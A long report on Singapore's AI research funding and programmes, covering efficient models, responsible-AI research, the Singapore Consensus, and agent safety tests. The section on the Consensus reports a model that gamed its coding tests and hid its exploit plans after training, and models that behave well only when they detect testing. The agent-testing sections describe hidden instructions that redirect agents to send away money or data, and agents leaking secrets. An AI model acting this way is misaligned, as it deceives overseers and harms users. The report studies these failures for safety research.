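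R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts process that token, and the model combines their results. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, about 6% of its total. The larger SEA-LION version 4.8, with 120 billion parameters, is also a mixture-of-experts model and does roughly a tenth of the calculations that a conventional model of its size would.

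Mixture-of-experts models save much less memory than computation. The next token may need different experts, so the whole model has to stay loaded. At 16 bits, the larger SEA-LION needs about 240 GB of memory, even though it does only as much computation as a model a tenth of its size. In a busy data centre, different users' tokens together use most of the experts, so the chips still have to read most of the parameters. These models therefore suit large providers better than a clinic with one computer.

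### Cheaper attention

Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. A document of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion pairs to compare for each attention head (one of the parallel units that make these comparisons). If the model compares each token with only the nearest 4,096 before it, the number falls to about 0.4 billion, but the model may miss a connection between the first page and the last. Some designs therefore keep full attention in a few layers, or use a first pass that needs little computing to choose which earlier tokens to examine.

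The model also has to remember two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has read. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes up

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

A 100,000-token document takes up 33 GB of memory, almost as much as the whole model stored at 4 bits per weight. It would take up 262 GB if Meta had not made groups of eight attention heads share their keys and values. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, the base of SEA-LION version 4.8, save more memory by replacing most attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size summary, however long the document is.

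### Chips designed with the model

If a chip has to expand a 4-bit model's numbers to 16 bits before calculating, the model saves less energy and computing than it could. Nvidia's recent chips can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, and developers can train models from the start to work at that precision. In 2025 Nvidia used mostly its 4-bit format to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model scored 62.58% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for an 8-bit version.

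More radical designs do some of the calculation inside the memory, so the model's parameters hardly have to move. These chips tend to be less precise, so they need models that tolerate small errors, and the people designing those models need to know which errors to expect. Universities can contribute because the work needs experts in both chip design and model design and may take years to lead to a product.

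### Measured savings in 2025 and 2026

Some of the clearest results from Singapore come from making models write less. Reasoning models write out a long chain of text before answering, and every token uses energy. In *CoT-Valve*, Ma, Wan and colleagues (2025) at NUS looked for a direction in a model's parameters that controls the length of this reasoning, so that one model can give long or short versions. When they applied the method to Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, its average answer on school mathematics problems fell from 741 tokens to 225, while accuracy fell from 95.07% to 94.92%. On much harder competition problems, it used 4,629 tokens instead of 6,827 and got one more problem wrong.

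The first result is a 70% cut with almost no loss, and the second is a 32% cut, so the easy problems contained more waste. In *Thinkless*, another NUS team (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) trained a model to use long reasoning only when a question needs it. The model used long reasoning 50% to 90% less often on several mathematics tests. Both teams counted tokens or reasoning chains, not electricity. Fewer tokens nearly always mean less energy, but the saving depends on the chip and on how many users share it.

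Google measured electricity use in daily operation and reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. AI chips used 58% of this, other processors and memory 25%, idle backup machines 10%, and cooling and other overheads 8%. Energy use per median request had fallen 33-fold in a year, mostly because of better models and software. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because it covers the whole system, although the median does not show how much energy the long, most energy-intensive requests use.

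In August 2026 NUS and the Swiss-based chipmaker STMicroelectronics opened a four-year laboratory for edge AI, which runs on or near a device instead of in a distant data centre. According to Xinhua's *National University of Singapore, STMicroelectronics launch lab on edge AI*, researchers there will work on algorithms, low-power memory, circuits and applications together, for uses including robots and drones. The laboratory had not published any energy savings by early December. Edge AI saves data centre electricity only when it replaces requests that would otherwise have gone there, and adding AI to a drone that could not run it before will increase the drone's energy use, even with an efficient chip.

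### What the NAIRD Plan is known to fund

The planned research centres are the only spending on resource-efficient AI that the government has publicly tied to the NAIRD Plan. If fundamental research received a third of the S$1 billion and the four priorities shared that third equally, resource-efficient AI would get about S$83 million, or S$17 million a year.

Other work on the subject has different or undisclosed funding:

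| Work | Funding | Link to the NAIRD Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Research centre for resource-efficient AI | NAIRD Plan | Direct, but no centre announced as open |
| NUS–STMicroelectronics laboratory | Not disclosed | None known |
| NUS seed grants | NUS Artificial Intelligence Institute | None known |
| Energy-efficient chips | RIE2030 semiconductor programme | Separate budget |
| Water recycling for data centres | RIE2030 sustainability research | Separate budget |

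The seed grants could still lead to NAIRD projects. The NUS Artificial Intelligence Institute's *Seed Grant Call* offers up to S$250,000 over two years for subjects including resource-efficient AI, to help researchers prepare proposals for outside funders. The two NUS papers on shorter reasoning came out in the first half of 2025, months before Teo's announcement, so they are better evidence of what Singapore's researchers could already do than of what the S$1 billion has funded.

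The semiconductor programme's S$800 million is nearly ten times the hypothetical S$83 million. The programme's research includes advanced packaging, which puts chips closer together so that data travels a shorter distance. If Singapore's public research produces a large energy saving, it may well come from this programme. The new AI centre would do best to work closely with the chip researchers rather than start a small chip programme of its own.

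### Does efficiency increase total use?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. The same could happen with AI. Suppose the price of an AI task falls in proportion to the energy it needs, $e$, and that use rises by about $\varepsilon$ per cent for each 1% fall in price. Total energy use is then proportional to

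$$e^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

If researchers halve the energy per task, total energy use falls by 29% when the elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, is 0.5, stays the same when it is 1, and rises by 41% when it is 1.5. Nobody has a reliable value of $\varepsilon$ for AI, and it probably differs between uses. The number of patients limits how many eye screenings a hospital does, but a software company may run ten times as many agents if each costs a tenth as much.

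There are examples of both outcomes. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) found that the world's data centres did 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity. More recently, computing has grown faster than efficiency. Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, even as the company made its models much more efficient. This doesn't prove a rebound, since demand for AI would have grown anyway, but it shows that total use can rise despite large savings per task.

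Singapore is unusual because the government limits data centre capacity. If operators already use all their power, halving the energy per task lets them do twice as much work with the same electricity and emissions. But they may have some unused capacity. Data centres used 3.4 terawatt-hours in 2020, while 1 GW of equipment running all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours. If greater efficiency increased demand enough, electricity consumption could therefore rise without any new buildings.

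If cheaper AI increases demand across the region, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand will provide much of the extra power. Singapore's earlier restrictions led some operators to build in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Reccessary's *Singapore aims to expand data center capacity 35% by green strategies*. EdgeProp reported that Malaysia expects data centres' share of its electricity supply to rise from 7% to a third by 2035. Thailand froze approvals for new data centres in 2026.

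The rebound objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that this research will cut emissions, but does little to weaken the claim that it will help Singapore do more within its limits. Teo made both claims in January. A cap on capacity, cleaner electricity or a carbon price can hold emissions down, and efficient AI makes such policies less burdensome.

### Why not leave it to companies?

Companies that run AI pay for the electricity and chips, so they have a strong reason to use less of both. Google achieved its 33-fold improvement in one year without a Singaporean grant. S$17 million a year would mostly fund work that such companies could do faster.

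Some of the methods that companies now depend on came from universities and public institutes. Researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo developed FlashAttention, which speeds up attention by moving less data between a chip's memories. GPTQ, a method of compressing models to 4 bits, came mainly from a public institute in Austria. A team at the University of California, Berkeley created vLLM, a widely used program for serving models to many users. All three began as fairly small projects and spread quickly because their authors published the code.

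Companies also have less reason to work on some problems. A large provider optimises its systems for thousands of chips and millions of users, which does little for a clinic with one machine. It may not check how compressing a model affects its performance in Burmese. Chipmakers want efficient chips, but they also want to sell more of them. Companies calculate their energy figures in different ways, and someone independent has to check them.

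Other governments have reached similar conclusions, so Singapore will have competition in public research as well. Under its *EU Frontier AI Initiative*, the European Commission plans to fund the training of an advanced, computationally efficient model, and another of its calls covers on-chip cooling and better scheduling of AI work in data centres. In 2024, Germany and France started a joint project on "frugal AI" for small devices, according to DFKI's *Resource-aware Edge AI enables AI applications on mobile devices* (2024).

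With a budget this small, a Singaporean centre should focus on model compression that preserves performance in Southeast Asian languages, independent measurement of energy use, and models designed with the country's chip researchers. General improvements to large commercial models would mostly duplicate the companies' work. The centre's researchers could also use data centres in Singapore's hot, humid climate to test whether savings achieved in the laboratory persist in daily operation.

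## Research on responsible AI

Responsible AI is a priority for the new research centres, but officials did not define it in either Teo's January speech or the RIE2030 Plan. They have explained at some length why Singapore needs AI that uses less energy, which is another priority.

### What the term covers

Lee's *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years to boost AI* (2026), the Straits Times report on the plan, limits the term "responsible AI" to protection against misuse. On this reading, a researcher might study jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety rules.

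Most people in the field use the term more broadly, to include reliability, fairness, testing and alignment, which means making systems pursue what their designers intend. If a bank's model rejects more loan applicants from one ethnic group for no good reason, that is clearly a failure of responsible AI in this broader sense, even though nobody has misused the model.

The government probably means responsible AI in the wider sense. In the January speech, Teo linked the subject to a 2025 AI safety conference that Yoshua Bengio had helped lead in Singapore, where participants discussed far more than misuse. The government is also starting a separate research programme on AI security, which would overlap heavily with a centre that studied only misuse. Singapore's AI safety institute spends much of its effort on failures that involve no attacker. The future centre's director could still choose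 a narrower agenda.

### The Singapore Consensus

The conference took place on 26 April 2025, during the first Singapore AI Research Week. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and members of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the shared research agenda that resulted.

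A committee of eight academics, including Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Luke Ong of NTU, wrote the first draft. They started from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs and 33 governments support, and from research agendas already published by companies, universities and government bodies. Everyone at the conference received the draft, and the writers revised it over several rounds of comments. They do not mention a vote in their account of the process, so "consensus" here means they kept what they judged to have broad support.

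Risk assessment, one of the agenda's three groups of research problems, covers how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. One method is the uplift study, in which one group of people attempts a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with an AI system and another group attempts it without. If the first group does no better, the system adds little to the danger, even if its answers seem knowledgeable.

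The development group covers how to specify what a system should do, build it, and check that it meets the specification. A central problem is reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted. In one case that Song and colleagues describe, a model found flaws in how its programming work was scored and used them to pass the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to plan such exploits, it learned to hide its plans.

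Control covers monitoring and intervention once a system is in use. For example, researchers want to know whether less capable AI systems can reliably supervise more capable ones, since people may be unable to check everything an advanced system does.

Song and colleagues also acknowledge that scientists don't know what goals or values today's AI systems have, if they have any. In practice, alignment researchers therefore work on behaviour and try to make AI act as intended.

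The agreement covers technical research on general-purpose AI and leaves out policy. The contributors spoke as individuals, so an OpenAI researcher's name on the list does not commit OpenAI. Some experts think people are likely to lose control of advanced AI, while others find this implausible. The participants agreed only that researchers need better ways to assess the risk.

Agreeing on which questions deserve study is much easier than agreeing on how dangerous AI is or who should pay for the work. The agenda also covers most of the field, so few participants had a reason to object. Even so, this much agreement among competitors was useful. Song and colleagues compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry.

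### What came of the second meeting

In January 2026 Teo said the government was still assessing whether a second meeting was needed. The meeting took place on 18 and 19 May, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. In July Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the results in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

The main change is a fourth group of problems, societal resilience, which was a small part of control in 2025. It covers ways to prepare for failures that prevention misses, such as shared incident reporting and faster repair of software after AI finds a flaw in it. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate group because misuse and malfunctions had increased during the year.

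They also gave more attention to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They estimated that these models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and noted that users can remove the models' safeguards. Another new concern was that models that can detect when they are being tested might behave well only during the test.

A companion report sets out ten principles for companies that build or use AI agents. "Least privilege", for instance, means an agent gets access only to what its task requires, and "interruptibility" means people can stop it. The evidence for the principles is uneven, and the contributors consider the safety of many agents working together largely an open research problem.

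Bengio and colleagues call the Consensus "not a policy document", although they sort its research topics by policy area for officials. They also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. This limits what any research budget can achieve, because companies might not run the safety tests a Singaporean centre produces, even if those tests are excellent.

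### The Digital Trust Centre and the safety institute

Singapore already has a public research centre for part of this work, the Digital Trust Centre at NTU, which Teo announced in June 2022 with S$50 million from IMDA and the NRF. At first it concentrated on privacy, secure data sharing and digital identity, according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. iTnews Asia's *Singapore launches centre to research digital trust technologies* lists fairness, accountability and safety among the other subjects of "trust technologies", and links the centre to the RIE2025 plan.

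Funding for the Digital Trust Centre began on 1 October 2022. In 2024 the government gave the centre a second role as Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The centre listed testing, safe model design, content assurance and governance among the institute's first areas of interest.

According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, IMDA develops policy and deals with foreign governments and institutes, while the centre leads the technical research with IMDA's help. The institute concentrates on testing whether AI works safely across languages and cultures, and whether agents work safely. It also studies effects on people, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

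The S$50 million is for the whole Digital Trust Centre, including its work on privacy and its target of training 100 researchers. The institute receives only part of this, and the government has not published the amount. Britain, by comparison, started its institute with £100 million.

The RIE2030 Plan adds an AI Security Programme, which the Singapore government divides into AI as a target, a tool and a threat. AI is a target when an attacker corrupts a model's training data or hides instructions in a document that an agent will read. It is a tool when defenders use it to detect intrusions sooner, and a threat when criminals use it to find weaknesses in other people's software. The programme is meant to turn research into working defences for government systems.

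The programme belongs to the SNDE Domain, as the NAIRD Plan does, but the government lists it under digital trust and security, separately from AI. Its money is therefore probably not part of the S$1 billion. Some projects, such as research on hidden instructions, would suit both the security programme and a responsible AI centre, so the two will need to agree on who does what.

### Testing agents in nine languages

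The institute's largest published exercise began as a joint project with eight other members of an international network of AI testing bodies, including those from Japan, Kenya and Britain. Singapore led the testing on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the testing on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

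The teams gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as a request to submit an application under a false identity. Others were harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away the user's money or data. A third kind was innocent but easy to handle badly, such as a request to post messages from a file when one of them contained a password.

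People who knew the language judged whether the agent had passed. The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller, open model averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%.

These rates make the agents look less safe than they were. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it could not operate its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A low score therefore reflects both dangerous behaviour and incompetence, and a more capable model could score better without being more cautious.

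English did slightly better than the other languages, with a pass rate of about 40% for the two models together, compared with roughly 35% overall. That lead could easily be chance. If the tasks were a random sample, the margin of error on 312 results (156 for each model) would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{312}} \approx 0.054$$

or about 5 percentage points either way. Seah and colleagues also ran each task only once per model, and errors in translating the tools caused some of the failures. The exercise does not show that agents are generally safer in English.

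Companies often use one AI model to judge another's work because human review is slow and expensive. Seah and colleagues compared two such judges with human reviewers. The better one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than people. A company that relied on an AI judge to check its Hindi customer service could miss many failures.

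Of Singapore's four official languages, the exercise included English and Mandarin but not Malay or Tamil. It also left out Thai and Vietnamese. The institute has covered some of this gap with a contest in which participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. In a summary on its page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the institute reports inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages, but gives no rates.

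### Leaks without an attacker

In a second study, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes looked at agents doing ordinary office work. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 12 tasks, half of them designed in each country. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times per model, for 720 runs in all.

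In one task, an AI agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes included a private reminder to consider suing that company. The agent had to send the reminder to colleagues and keep it out of anything the other company would receive. Another AI model then answered specific yes-or-no questions about what the agent had done.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely. Models A and B are closed, and Model C is open.

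| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7 | 15.0 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| B | 58.3 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| C | 23.3 | 26.7 | 19.2 | 18.3 |

The agents usually got most of a task right. Across the same groups of runs, they met 74% to 94% of the individual requirements for correctness and 80% to 100% of those for safety. But a business needs them to meet every requirement, since one email to the wrong person can leak a secret.

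Agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle confidential data. In one task, a customer whose laptop order was late pressed the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which it was not allowed to reveal. In Singapore's runs, Models A and C completed every part of that task correctly but never handled the data entirely safely. In a Korean task, agents had to copy software settings from a private store to a public one. In the Korean runs, Models A and B copied the settings perfectly but nearly always published secret information with them.

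Baek and colleagues stress how much the two institutes' scores differed, as a warning that such tests are hard to reproduce. On the measure in the table, though, their scores are fairly similar. The three models rank in the same order whichever institute ran the tasks, with Model B first in every column. The one big gap is in Model B's results on Singapore's tasks, and it comes mostly from correctness. The model was fully safe in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98% of Korea's, but fully correct in 58% of Singapore's runs and only 35% of Korea's.

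The study used one AI model both to play the user and to judge the results. This is a weakness because AI judges make mistakes, as the nine-language exercise helps to show. The narrow questions should reduce these errors but won't remove them. Twelve tasks are also too few to estimate how often agents leak data in real offices.

Companies can already use some of this work. In October 2026 IMDA published a guide to testing agents that draws on the institute's research and recommends checking every action an agent takes as well as its final answer. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the AI Verify Foundation, which promotes AI testing, accredited its first five private testing firms. Staff from four of the five contributed to the 2026 Consensus. Such overlap is natural in a small country and helps research reach the market, but it also means some of the people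 who set the research priorities work for firms that sell testing services.

### Can a small state be a neutral convener and tester?

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the 2026 Consensus alongside people from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. This is the best evidence that Singapore can bring rivals together. Singapore has no leading AI company of its own to protect, and it has good relations with both the United States and China.

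Its reach among governments is more uneven. Members of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes contributed in both years, but neither list of contributors includes an American federal official. An agreement on incident reporting or testing would need the US government's support to cover most of the leading laboratories.

Singapore's leaders are trying to turn scientific agreement into cooperation between governments. In September 2026, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How argued that countries with different rules could still find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). On 28 October, at an online leaders' meeting that Norway and Finland hosted, Prime Minister Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting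 pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues had recommended shared incident reporting three months earlier. The pilot is still a proposal, so it is too early to credit the meetings with a change in policy.

Singapore can do useful testing without the newest models. For example, anyone with access to public models can check whether AI judges miss failures in Telugu, which large companies may neglect to do. Bengio and colleagues list safety tests across many languages among the field's persistent needs.

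Other questions require access that Singapore does not have. In June 2026 IMDA and Microsoft agreed to explore ways to get access to frontier models for testing, but IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading developer of such models like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In October MDDI signed a memorandum with Anthropic for technical exchanges on evaluating its models. An Anthropic executive said the same day that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

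This is a serious limitation. The British institute has tested several models before their release, when a developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch. A tester who has to wait for the public version can only warn people who may already be using it. Outsiders also find it harder to tell whether a closed model is behaving well because it has recognised a test, since they can't look inside it.

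Open-weight models avoid part of the problem because researchers in Singapore can examine them fully, retrain them and try to break their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues want safeguards that survive such retraining, and consider careful filtering of the training data the hardest protection to remove so far. Singapore has its own reason to study this, because AI Singapore builds SEA-LION on other developers' open models and leaves safety training to the users. Results from open models may not apply to the strongest closed ones, but open models are themselves a large part of the risk.

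Singapore's commercial interests make its neutrality harder to defend. Anthropic opened its Singapore office on the day it signed the memorandum. GIC, the country's sovereign wealth fund, is a major investor in the company and led its US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. More than 1,500 officers at GovTech, the government's technology agency, use Anthropic's coding tool, according to Koh. The state is therefore an investor in the company, a customer, a host and a prospective tester of its models. It has also courted OpenAI, which has promised more than S$300 million for a laboratory.

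There is no evidence that these ties have softened a test result. Both agent studies are openly critical of the models they tested but don't name them, so no developer had to answer for a poor score and no customer could use the results to choose a product. This was reasonable because the researchers were mainly studying how to test agents, but leaving models unnamed will be harder to justify as the methods mature. If the institute named the models it tested and published its results whether or not the developer liked them, outsiders would have much more reason to trust it.

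The government has not published how much of the S$1 billion will go to responsible AI. A budget of S$83 million, the same hypothetical figure as for resource-efficient AI, would be well above the Digital Trust Centre's whole grant and could pay for a strong group with its own engineers and computing to work on open models. With S$10 million or S$20 million, the government would do better to expand the existing institute than to open another centre.

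## Applied research and AI for science in 2026

In February 2026, weeks after Teo's January announcement, the government set up a National AI Council under Prime Minister Wong. In that month's budget, Wong announced National AI Missions, which gave applied AI research new targets in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare. These four sectors produced about 40% of Singapore's GDP in 2025. The government wants each Mission to change how a whole sector works and to pose problems precise enough that leading AI companies will come to Singapore to solve them. In connectivity, for example, the port and airport have to handle more traffic with little extra land or staff.

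On 20 May, Teo announced an update of NAIS 2.0 with ten refreshed priorities, EDB reported. One covers research, and the others cover industry, government, talent, workforce skills, links within the AI community, computing, data, trust and international partnerships.

### What the Missions changed for research

The update kept the S$1 billion and the plan's three areas but narrowed the purpose of the applied research. In January, MDDI wanted this research to help industry, public agencies and the RIE Domains use AI. In May, the Singapore government made support for the Missions the research's first priority.

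The Missions only partly match the research budget. Manufacturing and connectivity share one RIE Domain and healthcare has its own, but no Domain covers finance. A university team working on money laundering therefore has a Mission but no obvious Domain to fund its research. Research on cutting the energy use of buildings falls within a Domain, but no Mission covers it.

Connectivity has the clearest funding. In July, the Ministry of Transport's *S$800 Million Committed to Research and Innovation for Transport and Connectivity* (2026) reported that the new transport research budget was more than double the previous one. Much of that research is on AI, but the transport programme funds it, not the NAIRD Plan.

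A Mission can help researchers by giving them real data and a user who wants the result. It can also pull them towards short projects, since a bank or a port will usually prefer a tool next year to a better method in five years. The new research centres should partly protect against this once they open, because their work is supposed to be long-term.

Most of the other AI schemes of 2026 promote the adoption of AI. Subhani (2026) reports in *Singapore unveils new initiatives to help companies harness AI* that the Champions of AI programme began in October with 24 companies, including Singapore Airlines and the bank DBS. Another programme aims to help 10,000 firms over three years to move from trying AI to using it in their operations. Neither programme is part of the NAIRD Plan.

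### The two Applied AI programmes

The RIE2030 Plan describes two Applied AI programmes but doesn't give their names, budgets or hosts. The Singapore government expects the programmes to build up AI engineering, train "bilingual" researchers, and find promising uses for AI that companies and agencies can test and expand. The May update splits the applied work into a core group of AI engineers and a group of bilingual researchers. The two programmes probably follow that split, though the government has not confirmed it.

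A*STAR's AI centre for manufacturing, for example, worked with the manufacturer Sunningdale Tech to develop a system that inspects products for defects. The system uses image recognition, which is well established. The hard part is collecting enough pictures of rare defects and keeping the system accurate when the lighting or the raw material changes. Based on early trials, the partners expect to save more than S$150,000 a year per product.

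The centre supported close to 30 firms between its launch in September 2024 and May 2026. Many factories can share some of its models, such as the one that predicts when machines need maintenance. Suppose a model costs S$500,000 to build and S$50,000 to adapt to each factory. Ten factories would spend S$1 million in total if they shared one model, compared with S$5 million if each built its own. The saving disappears if their machines differ so much that adapting the model costs nearly as much as building a new one.

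AI Singapore would be an obvious host for at least one of the programmes, since it already builds models with companies through 100 Experiments and trains engineers on those projects. Christian Wolfrum became its executive chairman on 1 July, succeeding Ho Teck Hua, who had led it since it began in 2017. MDDI asked Wolfrum, when he took over, to strengthen AI Singapore's role in producing research results under the NAIRD Plan. He seems unlikely to turn it into a purely academic funder, since he said that "research without industry impact is incomplete" and that industry without deep research is short-sighted.

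Wolfrum was also deputy president and provost of NTU when he took the job, and NTU will compete for NAIRD money. The same overlap existed under Ho, who was NTU's president. It is hard to avoid in a country with two big research universities, but AI Singapore will need clear rules on when its chairman must recuse himself, especially after the AGO audit found gaps in the declarations of NRF reviewers.

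### AI for Science

The AI for Science initiative uses AI to speed up research in other fields. The government announced it in October 2024 with S$120 million, after a series of workshops with scientists that year. *A Foundational Research Capabilities Report on AI for Science 2025*, a study for the NRF by Hippalgaonkar, Vissol-Gaudin and colleagues (2025), distinguishes AI for science from research on AI itself and from applied AI, which solves practical problems in a particular sector. Its model for AI for science is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which contributed to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

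The initiative funds larger projects that develop AI methods for a particular area of research through Challenge grants, and smaller, exploratory projects through Catalytic grants. By May 2026 the NRF had selected 19 teams out of a planned maximum of 20. If 20 teams shared the whole sum equally, each would get S$6 million, but the Challenge projects will presumably get more and the Catalytic ones less.

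The first eight projects, all with Challenge grants, started on 16 June 2026, 20 months after the announcement. The table draws on the National Research Foundation's *NRF announces eight inaugural projects under the AI-for-Science (AI4S) Initiative* (2026).

| Leading institutions | What the AI should do | Target for speed |
|---|---|---|
| NTU and Kyoto University | Find porous materials that control how ions and electrons cross surfaces in batteries and sensors | None given |
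| NUS and A*STAR | Read DNA, RNA and gene activity together, for example to predict disease risk | None given |
| Imperial Global Singapore and NUS | Check or prove that software works as intended, including parts of Linux | None given |
| NUS and the University of Toronto | Predict how to make new materials | None given |
| A*STAR | Design mRNA vaccines and the fat capsules that carry them | From months to hours |
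| Illinois ARCS and NUS | Simulate Southeast Asian farmland to help plan planting and trade | None given |
| A*STAR and Imperial Global Singapore | Find better catalysts | At least five times less time and cost |
| Cambridge CARES and NTU | Detect disease from routine blood counts | None given |

A foreign university or its Singapore branch helps lead six of the eight projects. The NRF is putting the teams on one campus, CREATE, so that AI researchers and other scientists work side by side. Working with foreign universities is a sensible use of a small budget, since Singapore doesn't have to hire every expert permanently. But if the foreign partners do most of the difficult AI work, fewer of the skills will stay in Singapore when the grants end.

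The blood-count project will use data that hospitals already generate but almost always discard. The machines that count blood cells record much more than the summary doctors see, and researchers at Cambridge found that this extra data can help detect iron deficiency and early kidney cancer. The team will train a general model on millions of samples, combining the raw measurements with images of blood cells, and apply it first to stroke and lung cancer. It also plans to release the model openly, which would help with rare diseases, where no single hospital has enough patients to train a model.

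The vaccine project has the most striking target, but designing the molecule is often a small part of developing a vaccine. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the sequence of their Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. Trials and manufacturing took most of the year. Faster design would matter more for personalised cancer vaccines, which need a new sequence for each patient. Better designs would also matter more if they led to fewer failures in trials.

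Some of the projects fit Hippalgaonkar and colleagues' definition only loosely. Checking Linux for errors and helping farmers plan their planting are practical tasks, and either project could have been in an applied AI programme. The work may be just as good, but the labels are a poor guide to how much Singapore spends on basic science.

### The Materials Data Foundry

The S$10 million Materials Data Foundry, which NUS leads with Toronto, shows most clearly how AI could change laboratory work. AI models can already propose far more new materials than anyone can make. In *Singapore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors* (Lee, 2026), Brandon Sutherland of the University of Toronto describes this gap as "only growing". Most models have been trained on idealised structures, in which every atom is in its proper place, with little data on how people make a material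 or how defects form in it.

The Foundry will try to supply that data. Take an alloy that should resist corrosion. The AI predicts its properties and suggests a recipe, including the ingredients, the temperature and the heating time. Robots make a batch of samples with slightly different recipes. Instruments measure each sample while it is forming, so the researchers can see, for instance, that an unwanted crystal appears above 920°C. They add the results to the dataset, failures included, and the AI learns from them before it suggests the next batch. (The alloy and the temperature are invented, but the steps follow the project's design.)

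The AI also needs a rule for choosing what to try next. The A*STAR and Imperial team will use Bayesian optimisation, among other methods, in its search for catalysts. A simple version gives each candidate $x$ a score

$$a(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted performance, $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty, and $\kappa$ sets how much the researchers value exploring. Suppose one catalyst has a predicted performance of 70 with an uncertainty of 2, and another has 65 with an uncertainty of 10. If $\kappa$ is 1, they score 72 and 75, so the laboratory tests the second. It looks worse on average, but it could turn out to be much better, and the test will teach the model more.

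There is no published estimate of how much faster the Foundry will develop materials. The NRF says that developing a new material typically takes years of trial and error, and Lee reports that the laboratory will run thousands of rapid experiments. Speed would be a less useful measure than the share of predicted materials the laboratory manages to make and how closely their properties match the predictions.

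A project in California shows why someone has to check the match. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab in Berkeley reported that their robots had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. In 2024, a group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop argued that none of them was new. They wrote that in about two-thirds of the cases, the robots had probably made a known compound whose atoms were less neatly ordered than the AI had predicted. The Foundry is right to want its models to learn real-world complications such as this disorder, but it will still need experienced chemists to examine what its robots make.

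### MARVEL-AI

In October 2026 the government put S$150 million into a second materials programme, MARVEL-AI (Materials Accelerator for Research, Venture and Enterprise Launchpad), which A*STAR leads. Its budget is 15 times the Foundry's. *Singapore invests S$150 million in AI materials discovery platform* (Cher, 2026) reports that it will cover metal alloys, polymers, ceramics and composites, for uses such as chips and chemicals. Like the Foundry, it runs a loop in which AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out. The main difference is that A*STAR also wants to take the materials through to industrial use.

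Cher reports that the platform could make 75 polymer samples in 24 hours, about 25 times as many as human researchers could, and that it can screen and test up to 470 alloys in a day, more than 400 times the usual number. These figures imply that people make about three polymer samples a day and test about one alloy. If those people work eight-hour days, a factor of three comes from the robots running 24 hours a day.

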